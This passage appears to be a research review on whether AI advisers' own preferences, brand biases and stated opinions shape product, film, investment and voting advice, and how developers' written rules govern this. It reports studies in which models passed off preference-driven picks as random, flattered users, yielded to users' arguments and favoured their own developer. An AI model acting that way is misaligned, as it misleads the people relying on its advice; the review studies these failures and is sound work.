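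The language of a question can also be a useful clue. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) tested recommendations of suppliers. Global companies dominated the answers to questions in English, but in one category the same model named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. Someone who writes in Polish probably wants a company that serves Poland. A model could serve users better by asking where they are or what they like to eat.

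### Advice that fits and advice that matches

None of these audits measures whether the recommended products are good. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) illustrates why this is difficult with a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000. Anyone can check that a five-seat car is a mistake, but a model that recommends a Honda Odyssey when people on a forum suggested a Toyota Sienna has only disagreed with them, since both cars might suit the family and the forum's suggestion might be wrong.

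To test whether recommendations met buyers' requirements, the researchers used 149 Reddit requests that specified a car's transmission or which wheels it drives. Seven models answered each request three times, and the researchers checked the recommended cars against official records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed that 34 of the 3,129 answers broke the buyer's requirement and 356 met it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus had no confirmed errors, while Mistral's 14B model had the most, at 3.8% of its answers.

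The low rates offer limited reassurance because the researchers couldn't determine whether most of the answers met the requirement. For Mistral, they could decide only 35 of 447 answers, and 17 of those 35 broke the requirement. GPT-5 met the requirement in all 80 of its decided cases. The decided cases aren't a random sample, so neither result gives a true error rate. The check also didn't cover price or anything else the buyer had asked for.

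The models' car recommendations matched Reddit's top suggestion only 5% to 7% of the time, and matched any Reddit suggestion 21% to 25% of the time. Every model would score very poorly if quality were measured by these matches.

Hallak and colleagues then checked whether the models had overlooked better suggestions. They showed six models their own recommendation next to one from Reddit, without revealing where either came from, and asked which suited the request better. The models preferred the Reddit suggestion in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases, counting a preference only if it stayed the same when the two options were swapped. This doesn't prove that the models' own choices were better, since a model may make the same mistake twice. Llama 8B had the lowest rate partly because it often chose whichever option came first.

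A separate test used 500 product searches for which people had labelled the relevant products. For each search, the models chose between one exact match and three irrelevant products. Claude chose correctly 73.6% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Cut-off product titles and faulty labels probably explain some of the errors. Even so, the same models almost never broke a confirmed requirement for a car, a task that seemed harder, so success on one measure of fit doesn't guarantee success on another.

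### Does brand preference make advice worse?

Chu and Hou describe brand as a tiebreaker, and most of their results support this. If two moisturisers are the same, a buyer who gets the famous one loses nothing, but the unknown company loses a sale. That loss could become serious if millions of buyers get the same answer.

Claude is an exception, since it often chose the real brand even when a competing product had a better rating. The models' preference for impressive claims can also lower the quality of their recommendations more directly. When Chu and Hou kept the products identical but added an invented clinical trial to one fictional brand's description, that brand won 73.3% of the time. The false claim had as much effect as 0.17 extra stars. Appeals to urgency, such as limited stock, worked only 11.6% of the time. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), where the tasks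 had a correct choice, adding prestigious affiliations such as MIT reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 32.5%, so these cues did more than break ties.

Calling brand a tiebreaker also assumes that the model compares all the options. When every list of drills names only DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, Craftsman is never compared on price or rating. Brand preference could cause most of its harm at this earlier step, by keeping a better product out of the comparison. Audits have found that brand decides between equal products and sometimes outweighs a better rating. None has measured how often brand preference leaves an ordinary buyer with a worse product, because that would require independent evidence about which product was best for each buyer.

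### Do stated preferences carry over into advice?

POBs, the forced-choice survey from IBM, records models' stated preferences but not whether those preferences affect their recommendations. Most brand audits record recommendations without separately asking the model about its preferences.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared the preferences of five unnamed frontier models with their recommendations. The models said which entity they preferred in every pair from a list of 72 and, in separate conversations, advised a user which of the two to donate to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, their allocations correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often when the request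 involved entities they ranked low.

These correlations are very high, but part of the reason may be that the two questions are so similar. A model might answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" by judging which cause does more good. In that case the advice reflects a judgement about the user's question rather than a private taste. The prompt also described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. In a revised version of the study, Slama and colleagues gave the simulated users priorities of their own, some of which conflicted with the model's preferences. All five models still gave advice that fitted the models' own preferences.

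In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, because the user explicitly asked the model to leave its preferences out. The models first scored 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. Then, in a new conversation, a group of friends asked the model to settle an argument by picking one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

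Giving GPT-5.5 a source of randomness helped only if it left no room for interpretation. With a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often looked at the time first and then decided which digits would mean which activity. With a coin flip it fell to 0.14. Most of the Claude and Gemini models tested were biased too, although Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were not when they reasoned at maximum length. The models usually presented the choice as random, so the friends had no way to notice. (The same paper found that Claude models favoured Anthropic in investment and career advice.)

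Betley and colleagues checked whether the models were choosing what would be best for the friends. They asked for separate scores of how good each activity would be for the user, and the scores for the models' own preferences usually explained the picks better. But the two sets of scores were so similar that the researchers can't rule out that the models were choosing for the friends' benefit. Even then, the models should have picked at random, because the friends had asked for that.

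Preferences seem to have much less effect on how well a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models by telling them that if their essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which text was which preferred the one written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do its best produced the better text 76.8% of the time. Slama and colleagues likewise found differences of less than one percentage point in the accuracy of two models' answers, the opposite pattern in a third, and no effect on complex tasks. A model that prefers one laptop may therefore recommend it more often, but there is little sign that it would research the other less carefully.

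Whether a model's stated preference carries over to its recommendations also depends on how researchers ask for the preference, as Mahajan and colleagues found with values and dilemmas. Some models state no preference to test. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) had to exclude Claude from part of its analysis because the model stayed neutral when asked for its principles.

These correlations compare options within a single model. They show that GPT-5.5 tends to pick the activities it likes, but they don't test whether a model with more or stronger opinions gives worse advice than a neutral one. No study appears to have compared models' scores on a neutrality test such as POBs with the quality of their recommendations. Researchers could do this by asking each model for its favourite product, describing buyers whose needs clearly call for a different one, and counting how often the model still recommends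 its favourite.

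## Experiments on advisers that state an opinion

A model's preferences can carry over into its recommendations, but audits of models don't measure how those recommendations affect people, so researchers need experiments with users. An adviser's stated opinion might make people like the adviser more, accept its suggestions more often, make better decisions or change their own views. These outcomes can conflict, and few experiments measure more than two of them.

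### Film recommendations between people

An early argument for recommenders that share opinions comes from *INSPIRED* (2020), a study of 1,001 online chats in which one person recommended films to another. The researchers hired 1,594 US crowd-workers, and those recommending films first read tips on sociable ways to do so. At the end of each chat, the other person accepted or rejected the film and could watch its trailer.

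The researchers counted a recommendation as successful if the person watched more than half of the trailer and rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, which happened in 532 chats. They counted 135 chats as unsuccessful because the person rejected the film, or accepted it but then lost interest in the trailer. They left out the other 334 chats.

Annotators labelled the recommenders' sentences by strategy, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success changed with each strategy. The table's last column shows their coefficients converted to percentages, assuming the regression used simple counts.

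| Strategy | Example | Coefficient | Change in odds per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | "Oh, I love Disney as well." | 0.23 | +26% |
| Encouragement | "You should definitely watch it!" | 0.20 | +22% |
| Personal opinion | "I really like Disney's more recent princesses" | 0.12 | +13% |
| Credibility | Facts about the plot, cast or awards | 0.09 | +9% |
| Personal experience | "I have Disney+ and watched it everyday!" | 0.05 | +5% (not significant) |

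A single opinion has a small effect. About 80% of the chats in the analysis were successful, and increasing the odds by 13% would raise the success rate to about 82%.

The regression also doesn't show that opinions caused the success, because nobody assigned recommenders at random to share or withhold them. Someone who knows and loves a film may have more to say about it and may also be better at judging who else would like it. Success could also lead to more opinions, if people who like a suggestion keep chatting and draw them out. When the researchers added the film's genre, popularity and release date to the regression, the coefficient for personal opinion stayed at 0.12. So the film's general appeal probably doesn't explain the result, but how well it suited the person receiving the recommendation still might.

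Accepting a recommendation is also different from being satisfied with it. Only 12 of the 1,001 people rejected the film outright, while 123 accepted it and later reported that they weren't interested, some perhaps having accepted out of politeness. The stricter definition of success avoids this problem, but it still depends on a trailer that lasts less than five minutes. Nobody asked whether people later watched the film or enjoyed it, so a recommender who oversold a bad film could still have counted as successful.

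### What a chatbot can honestly say about itself

The researchers also trained two chatbots on these conversations, one with the strategy labels and one without. Twenty-eight people talked to both, and more of them preferred the chatbot with the labels on fluency, consistency, naturalness, persuasiveness and engagement. This comparison did not test the effect of stating opinions, because the final chatbot gave either an encouraging reply or the longest one available. The researchers had tried several combinations of strategies and found that encouragement alone worked best.

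A person who says she loved a film is reporting her own experience, and a friend can weigh the remark against what he knows of her taste. The same sentence from a language model describes an experience the model did not have. A chatbot trained on human conversations can easily learn to write such sentences, because people often say them when they recommend films.

A model can judge a film without pretending to have watched it. For example, it can report that reviewers praised the acting but found the ending slow, or that the film resembles two others the user enjoyed, both of which the user can check.

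In the *INSPIRED* regression, personal experience had the weakest link with success of the five strategies in the table, which gives developers little reason to fake experiences. However, annotators found only 564 such sentences, compared with 2,599 opinions, so the regression could have missed a modest effect. Similarity had the strongest link, which is more worrying because a model that tells every user it shares their taste is flattering them.

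In a better test, the same chatbot would recommend the same film to randomly chosen people, stating an opinion to only half of them, and everyone would then say how much they enjoyed the film. This would separate the effect of the opinion from how well the film suited each person.

Some users seem to prefer an adviser that doesn't flatter them. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people use a laptop adviser built to limit persuasive language. A separate program ranked the laptops, and the language model only described them. Six of the seven said they would use or try such an adviser. One liked that it "didn't try telling me what a wonderful choice I made", and another saw no agenda in its answers. Two raised the possibility that a commercial version would steer them towards more expensive laptops.

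The study can't show that neutrality made the adviser popular, because it had only seven participants and no opinionated version for comparison. It also found that neutral wording doesn't make a ranking easy to understand. The adviser explained its ranking through "penalties" for each unmet requirement, and this explanation caused the most serious problems in the study. Although the adviser stated no opinion, it applied a criterion of its own when it ranked a laptop lower because of storage, which confused a participant who had never asked about storage.

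### Direct recommendations and feedback on the user's own reasoning

An adviser can also help without recommending anything. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two GPT-4o assistants for an investment task. RecommendAI named funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked users to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments on risks, overlaps and gaps. It was instructed to avoid recommending specific funds.

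Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. They worked first without an assistant, then once with each assistant, in random order. The table shows how many people answered positively, followed by averages for effort and time.

| Outcome | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the assistant | 15 | 16 |
| Found it helpful | 15 | 17 |
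| Gained new insights | 14 | 11 |
| Would use such an assistant | 18 | 16 |
| Preferred it overall | 11 | 10 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 18 | 14 |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 9 | 14 |
| Effort score (higher means harder) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Minutes spent on the task | 8.6 | 17.5 |

The two assistants were almost equally trusted and popular, with a difference of one person on each measure. RecommendAI took half the time and gave more people new ideas. One user compared it to a friend who knows a lot about finance. Another admitted following its suggestions without much thought.

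RecommendAI and ExtendAI differed most in how people felt before and after they saw how their investments had performed. With RecommendAI, 18 people were confident in their decision but only nine were satisfied with the result. With ExtendAI, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on RecommendAI, or felt less responsible for its choices and blamed it when they lost money. But satisfaction is a poor measure of decision quality here, because the researchers invented the prices and a good decision can still lose money.

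Diversification is a better measure, because the imaginary client wanted a diversified portfolio. People's funds covered an average of 3.0 more countries after they used ExtendAI and 2.3 more after they used RecommendAI. ExtendAI was also slightly better at balancing investments across countries, while RecommendAI was slightly better across industries. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between people (the standard deviations for the number of countries were 5.9 and 4.2), and the researchers ran no significance tests. The study therefore gives only weak support for their conclusion that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes.

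The two assistants also differed in several ways at once. ExtendAI users spent about eight minutes writing out their reasoning before they got any feedback, and the writing might have helped them even without feedback. The researchers could have isolated the effect of a direct recommendation by asking RecommendAI users to write a plan first too.

In interviews, people who were still making up their minds benefited most from ExtendAI. Those with a finished plan tended to dismiss its comments or look for ones that confirmed what they already thought. An earlier study of airline pilots, which Reicherts and colleagues cite, also compared recommendations with continuous support for the pilots' own reasoning. The pilots accepted continuous support more readily than recommendations and relied on it less blindly, but they decided faster with both.

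### Summaries of other people's opinions

An adviser can influence a purchase without recommending anything or stating its own view. Amazon, for example, shows shoppers an AI-written summary of what customers think of a product. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how such summaries affect shoppers. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

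The 278 American participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, and again after seeing an AI summary and four customer reviews, one after the other. Half the participants always saw the summary first. The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each real summary by reversing its judgements, for example by changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use".

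On average, reading a summary shifted people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, and their intention to buy by 0.61, in the direction of the summary's tone. The size of the shift depended heavily on the summary's tone and on when people read it. The table shows the shifts in attitude that the researchers' statistical model predicts for someone whose earlier rating was average.

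| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Negative summaries may have had more influence than positive ones partly because the product descriptions had already made a good impression, leaving ratings more room to fall than to rise. The effect of order is less open to other explanations, because the researchers assigned the order at random. The summary had less influence on people who had read the reviews first and already had an opinion. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary.

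When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, but some may have underestimated the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, the summary had changed a person's rating more than the reviews had, yet the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. The opposite mismatch occurred in only about 5% of cases. The evidence for unrecognised reliance is indirect, because the researchers asked which source was helpful, and a person can know that a summary changed their mind and still consider it unhelpful.

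The experiment measured attitudes and intentions, not whether anyone chose a better product. There was no correct answer, because the researchers had reversed some of the summaries. But the results show that a text without "I think" or "I recommend" can change what people want to buy, so a rule that only banned stated opinions would not prevent this influence.

### Advisers that share the user's decision or the user's reasons

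Two advisers can recommend the same thing for different reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. A questionnaire had already measured their values. Each person read replies from three chatbots and chose which one to ask about a similar decision.

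For someone who values caring for others above achievement, one chatbot recommended going to the party because being there shows care. Another recommended going because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

In 40% of cases, people chose the chatbot that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision. They chose the one that matched both in 31% of cases and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. The first chatbot led the one that matched both by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7). Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view if it rests on values they share.

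The design allows a simpler explanation. Two of the three chatbots always recommended the option that the person's values favoured, so people who wanted that option split their choices between two chatbots, while people who wanted the other option had only one. Together, those two chatbots received 60% of choices. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and didn't ask people what they would do. Someone who values caring for others might still prefer to prepare for the presentation.

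A fourth chatbot that recommended the opposite decision for the opposite reasons would have balanced the comparison. The researchers had written such replies but didn't show them.

The preference for the third chatbot disappeared when people considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, such as answering an angry public comment or screening job applicants. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by 12.9 points from the chatbot that shared only their reasons to the one that also shared their decision. People were more reluctant to use any chatbot when it would have more control. They declined all three 12% of the time when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Those with the strongest values were the most likely to decline a consultation or a draft.

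The paper measures which adviser people select, though it describes its subject as reliance. Participants didn't have to follow any advice, and dilemmas like these have no correct answer to judge a decision against. The results can help a developer who wants people to consult a chatbot, but they don't show whether an adviser that shares someone's reasons helps that person choose well.

### People like agreement, but disagreement may change more minds

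In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) measured how much people liked an opinionated chatbot and how much it changed their views. A representative sample of 1,000 people in Britain talked to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, including higher taxes for the rich and research on animals. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the proposal, choosing the side at random.

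People gave higher ratings to a model that shared their opinion. The correlation between favouring the proposal and trusting the model was 0.29 when the model argued for it and −0.24 when it argued against. The correlations for perceived competence were 0.23 and −0.20. These effects are modest, but larger than those of matching the model's personality to the user's. People also found a model more persuasive when it agreed with them.

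But their opinions changed more after they talked to a model that disagreed with them. On a five-point scale, people moved an average of about 0.2 points towards the model's position. This average is fairly reliable because the researchers chose the model's position at random.

The evidence that disagreement was more persuasive is weaker. The correlations between people's starting opinions and how far they moved were only about 0.19 and 0.10 in size, and part of that could be regression to the mean. Someone whose first answer is unusually extreme will tend to give a more moderate answer the second time, whatever the chatbot says. That change looks like persuasion if the chatbot disagreed with them, and like a failure to persuade if it agreed. A group that answered the questions twice without talking to a chatbot would have shown how much of the difference came from this.

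Every model in that experiment took a side, so Eder and colleagues could compare agreement with disagreement but could not compare either with neutrality. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) included a balanced chatbot in a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They asked 83 people whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each person then talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. One always opposed the person's view, one always supported it, and the third gave an argument for each side. The last column shows how often people expressed agreement when they later discussed the topic with a human partner.

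| Chatbot | People | Changed their stance | Trust (out of 7) | Later expressions of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 | 39% |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 | 49% |

The chatbot that disagreed with people changed the most minds, but people trusted it least. They trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the one that agreed with them, which fits the PARETO study, where both sides gave balanced political answers high approval.

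A third of people changed their stance even after talking to a chatbot that supported it, so opposition added about 26 to 28 percentage points, not 59. Becoming unsure counted as a change, and many people probably had no firm view to begin with.

Even that estimate is uncertain. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not pass the correction for multiple comparisons that Song and colleagues apply to some of their other results. The difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots is just short of significance even without a correction, although a summary table lists it as significant. The study also used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete.

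The question about economic growth has no agreed answer, so it's unclear whether the 16 people who changed their stance reasoned better or simply gave in. In their comments, people often praised the opposing chatbot's logic. A few found it pushy, and two noticed that it changed sides when they did. The researchers had instructed it to disagree with whatever the person thought, so it had no stable opinion.

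A developer may therefore have to choose between a chatbot that users like and one that persuades them. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings will probably reward agreement. Users may then find the chatbot more pleasant but hear fewer reasons to reconsider a bad choice.

### When the user changes the adviser's opinion

An adviser's stated opinion is informative only if it doesn't depend on who is asking. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tested how well a model maintains its position in an argument. They gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. Another spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose them. The third group debated a version that had also been given personal details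 such as their age, job, general attitudes and reasons for their opinion.

On a five-point scale, people's answers changed by an average of 0.75 points after reading the statement, 0.87 after the ordinary debate and 0.93 after the personalised one. These averages count changes in either direction, so people who hardened their original view raise them as much as people who were persuaded. The ordinary ten-minute debate changed answers by only 0.12 points more than the statement did, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about 83 people.

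The model changed its position more than the people did. Its stated position after the debate had moved by an average of 1.19 points in the ordinary version and 1.48 in the personalised one. The gap between person and model narrowed in 133 of 166 debates, and in 89 of those the model moved more than the person. A change of position on either side was most likely after a turn in which the person told a personal story.

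The researchers assigned the model its opinion in a prompt, and a model might defend a preference from its training more firmly. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the result fits the Brazilian conversations, in which assistants came to mirror the user. If shopping advice works the same way, a buyer who argues for an unsuitable laptop could persuade the adviser to endorse it, then treat the endorsement as independent support.

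People may not notice this. Participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues sensed that the gap had narrowed, but by much less than the researchers measured. They also rated the personalised version as no more flattering than the ordinary one.

### Deliberate persuasion and disclosure

A model that tries to persuade people can have a larger effect than the short debates suggest. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. An adviser that mentions a preference in passing may have much less influence than these models, which were set to persuade.

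Models may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a model was instructed to strengthen people's views, weaken them or talk about something other than politics. Across issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, the conversations made people less confident in their beliefs but did not make them more confident. The effects lasted for up to 21 days. This fits the small effect of the reinforcing chatbot. It is somewhat reassuring about the risk that an agreeable adviser will harden its users' views, but less so about the risk that an adviser will talk a buyer out of a sound choice.

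Political views may be harder to shift than a choice between two cameras, because most people have already heard arguments about economic policy but few have a firm opinion about a particular camera. Wang and colleagues found that one short summary could move ratings by more than a point. Experiments on political persuasion may therefore underestimate how easily an adviser can influence a purchase.

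Telling people about an attempt to persuade them can reduce its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy positions with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. The researchers chose issues on which an earlier study had found strong persuasion, which left more room for a reduction. Their statistical method also pulls each issue's estimate towards the average, which makes uniform results more likely.

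Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced even people who knew about the bias, so a warning may weaken persuasion without removing it. The content of the warning probably matters too. Telling buyers that "the seller pays for this recommendation" gives them a specific reason to look at the alternatives, while "I prefer this laptop" discloses a preference without explaining its source.

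## Written rules on opinions, and the case of voting advice

Whether a model states a preference, and whether it discloses an interest behind it, depends partly on its developer's written rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of theirs. Both companies want their models to stay out of party politics but let them give opinions more freely on matters of taste. The two companies start from different defaults, and both let other businesses change the rules.

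### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, with sample answers. How the model should answer depends on the type of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. On a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance. Basic violations of human rights are an exception, so the model should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

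When a question has several sides, the model should give the strongest arguments for each. How much attention each side gets should depend on how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria conflict when a popular view has weak evidence, and the model then has to prioritize one.

If a user asks whether the model prefers the current or the former president, it should reply that it has no personal political beliefs and offer to discuss both. If asked whether it believes in affirmative action, it may disclaim any opinion, or it may begin with "I believe" but say only that the topic is complex and that each side has arguments. When a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, the model in OpenAI's sample answer flips an imaginary coin and gets "yes". This is a risky way to avoid stating a preference, because Betley and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's supposedly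 random picks closely followed its own preferences.

OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users through selective emphasis or omission, so the rules cover covert slant as well as stated opinions.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a set of written character traits. One describes Claude as "generally happy to offer opinions or views", except on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control and political parties, where it should inform people without taking sides. The company's constitution of January 2026 keeps professional reticence on such subjects as the default.

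The two companies also give different reasons for withholding opinions. OpenAI's sample answer about the presidents denies that the model has political beliefs, while Claude's trait is that offering an opinion is not its place. Whether or not models have beliefs, Slama and colleagues found that their stated preferences predicted their advice. A user who hears "I have no preferences" may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing like a preference affects the answer, an impression that declining to share a view doesn't create.

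### Who has to follow the rules

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the highest level, but objectivity is a default that developers and users can change if they do so explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible, and that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't change with the mood of a conversation.

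In one of OpenAI's examples, a business building on the model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks what it believes, the model should argue against the policy under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Its rules are stricter for ChatGPT, where it promises never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

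Anthropic's standards for political answers apply on its own platforms, and customers who build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own views. The same model can therefore withhold political opinions in Anthropic's app and be partisan in a customer's, so a neutrality score measured in Anthropic's app is weak evidence of how neutral the model is elsewhere.

The rules also describe how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an independent audit of 16 models, scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 at 79% on OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better on presenting varied political opinions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are now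 old, and the audit predates the current versions of both companies' rules.

The quoted Model Spec text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarizes the December 2025 and August 2026 updates without mentioning any change to the rules on opinions, although the August update clarified how models should handle false premises.

### Government contracts and advertising

The US order of July 2025 requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful on factual questions and to be neutral and nonpartisan. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour, which critics can fairly call a political choice in a rule about neutrality. Developers may still build in an ideological judgement if the user prompts it or can readily see it. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to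 write the order's principles into contracts and to ask vendors for supporting documents. These rules don't cover what a chatbot tells the public, but a developer that sells the same model to agencies and the public may prefer to train it once for both.

Commercial interests fall under different rules. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other language model company, and nobody can override this rule. In its example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan for light coding and email, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence the answers. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of advertisements.

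These promises don't stop shops from using a model to promote their own products. In another of OpenAI's examples, a store instructs its assistant to steer customers towards its products, and the model should comply. Buyers can allow for this, as they would with a human salesperson, but only if they know that the assistant belongs to the store.

Users have to trust the developer's promise about advertisements unless outsiders check it. Outsiders could do this by asking the model for the same recommendation before and after a company starts to advertise, and comparing how often the company's products appear.

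### A laptop, a film, a school and a party

The rules are worded differently but use the same four tests: whether the user wanted an opinion, whether evidence or the user's own criteria can settle the matter, how contested the matter is, and whether anyone with an interest in the answer has disclosed that interest. The table shows how these tests apply to four requests.

| Request | What the user wants | What can settle it | How contested it is | Interests to disclose |
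|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop | A choice | Budget, weight and published tests | Hardly at all | Commissions, advertisements, a shop's own stock |
| A film | A choice, often with a reason to be keen | The user's taste, in part | Widely, but with little at stake | Promotion by a studio or streaming service |
| A school for a child | A shortlist, sometimes a choice | Distance, fees and admission rules, but not the value of a religious education | Strongly, on some criteria | Payments from schools |
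| A party to vote for | Information, a match or a verdict | Parties' recorded positions, but not how much each issue matters | Very strongly | Parties' plans to tax or regulate AI companies |

A model should recommend one specific laptop, and OpenAI asks for concrete, practical advice. If several laptops fit equally well, the model can describe its final pick as arbitrary. Neither company's rules prevent the model from giving an opinion on which film to watch, and a poor suggestion wastes the user's evening.

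Recommending a school is harder because it combines a factual search with a dispute about values. A model can rule out schools that are too far away or too expensive. If the parents say they want a religious school, the model can apply that criterion without endorsing religious education. If they haven't mentioned religion, the model should ask whether it matters rather than guess from a surname. Similarly, OpenAI treats it as a violation when a model infers a user's culture from their clothes and suggests recipes to match. The child's interests may also differ from what the parents ask for, so a model that only matched the parents' criteria could recommend a school that doesn't suit the child.

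OpenAI is more restrained on large personal decisions. Its sample answer to a user who asks whether to leave a boyfriend is that only the user can decide, followed by a question about when things changed. A parent choosing between two suitable schools may reasonably get the same kind of answer, along with a clear explanation of how the schools differ.

A chatbot can't recommend a party the way it recommends a laptop, even if the voter supplies a list of demands. To rank parties, it has to decide how a promise on housing compares with one on immigration, and people vote differently partly because they disagree about that. Poor advice also affects more than the person who receives it, because a chatbot that gives the same poor advice to many voters could affect who governs. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI for political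 information during the 2024 British election.

### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids

In October 2025, a week before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots. According to Euronews (2025), it had used 200 voter profiles for each party to compare ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French assistant Le Chat with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that ask people to respond to policy statements and then show how closely each party agrees with their answers.

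According to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. D66, the SP, the VVD and the PvdD came first much less often. According to the fuller text in Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK hardly ever came first, even when the user's views exactly matched theirs.

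The design allows a rough estimate of how much of this was error. The results name ten parties. If each party had the same number of profiles, supporters of the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA made up at most 20% of the simulated voters. At least 36% of the recommendations must then have matched supporters of other parties with one of those two. Some of these errors may have been between similar parties, but the total is far too high for a useful voting aid.

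A test of political lean could have missed the problem, because the chatbots' recommendations were close to balanced between right and left. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that 30% went to the PVV and 25% to GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots seem to have recognised which side a voter was on, but they then sent right-leaning voters to one large party and left-leaning voters to another, so supporters of the centre and of smaller parties got the worst advice. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the authority considered the bias clear but not deliberate.

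The authority's results don't explain why the chatbots preferred these two parties. Familiarity may be a reason, since shopping assistants also seem to favour familiar brands. The two parties had won the most seats in the previous election, in 2023, so their names and positions had probably appeared more often in the models' training data. The authority could have tested whether familiarity was the cause by repeating the test with the parties' names removed and their programmes supplied as text.

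The test also uses Kieskompas and StemWijzer as the standard. That is reasonable for a profile that matches a party on every statement, but less so for a voter with mixed views, because the two tools could give that voter different advice. The test covered chatbots from autumn 2025, which newer models have replaced.

### When the evidence about parties is incomplete

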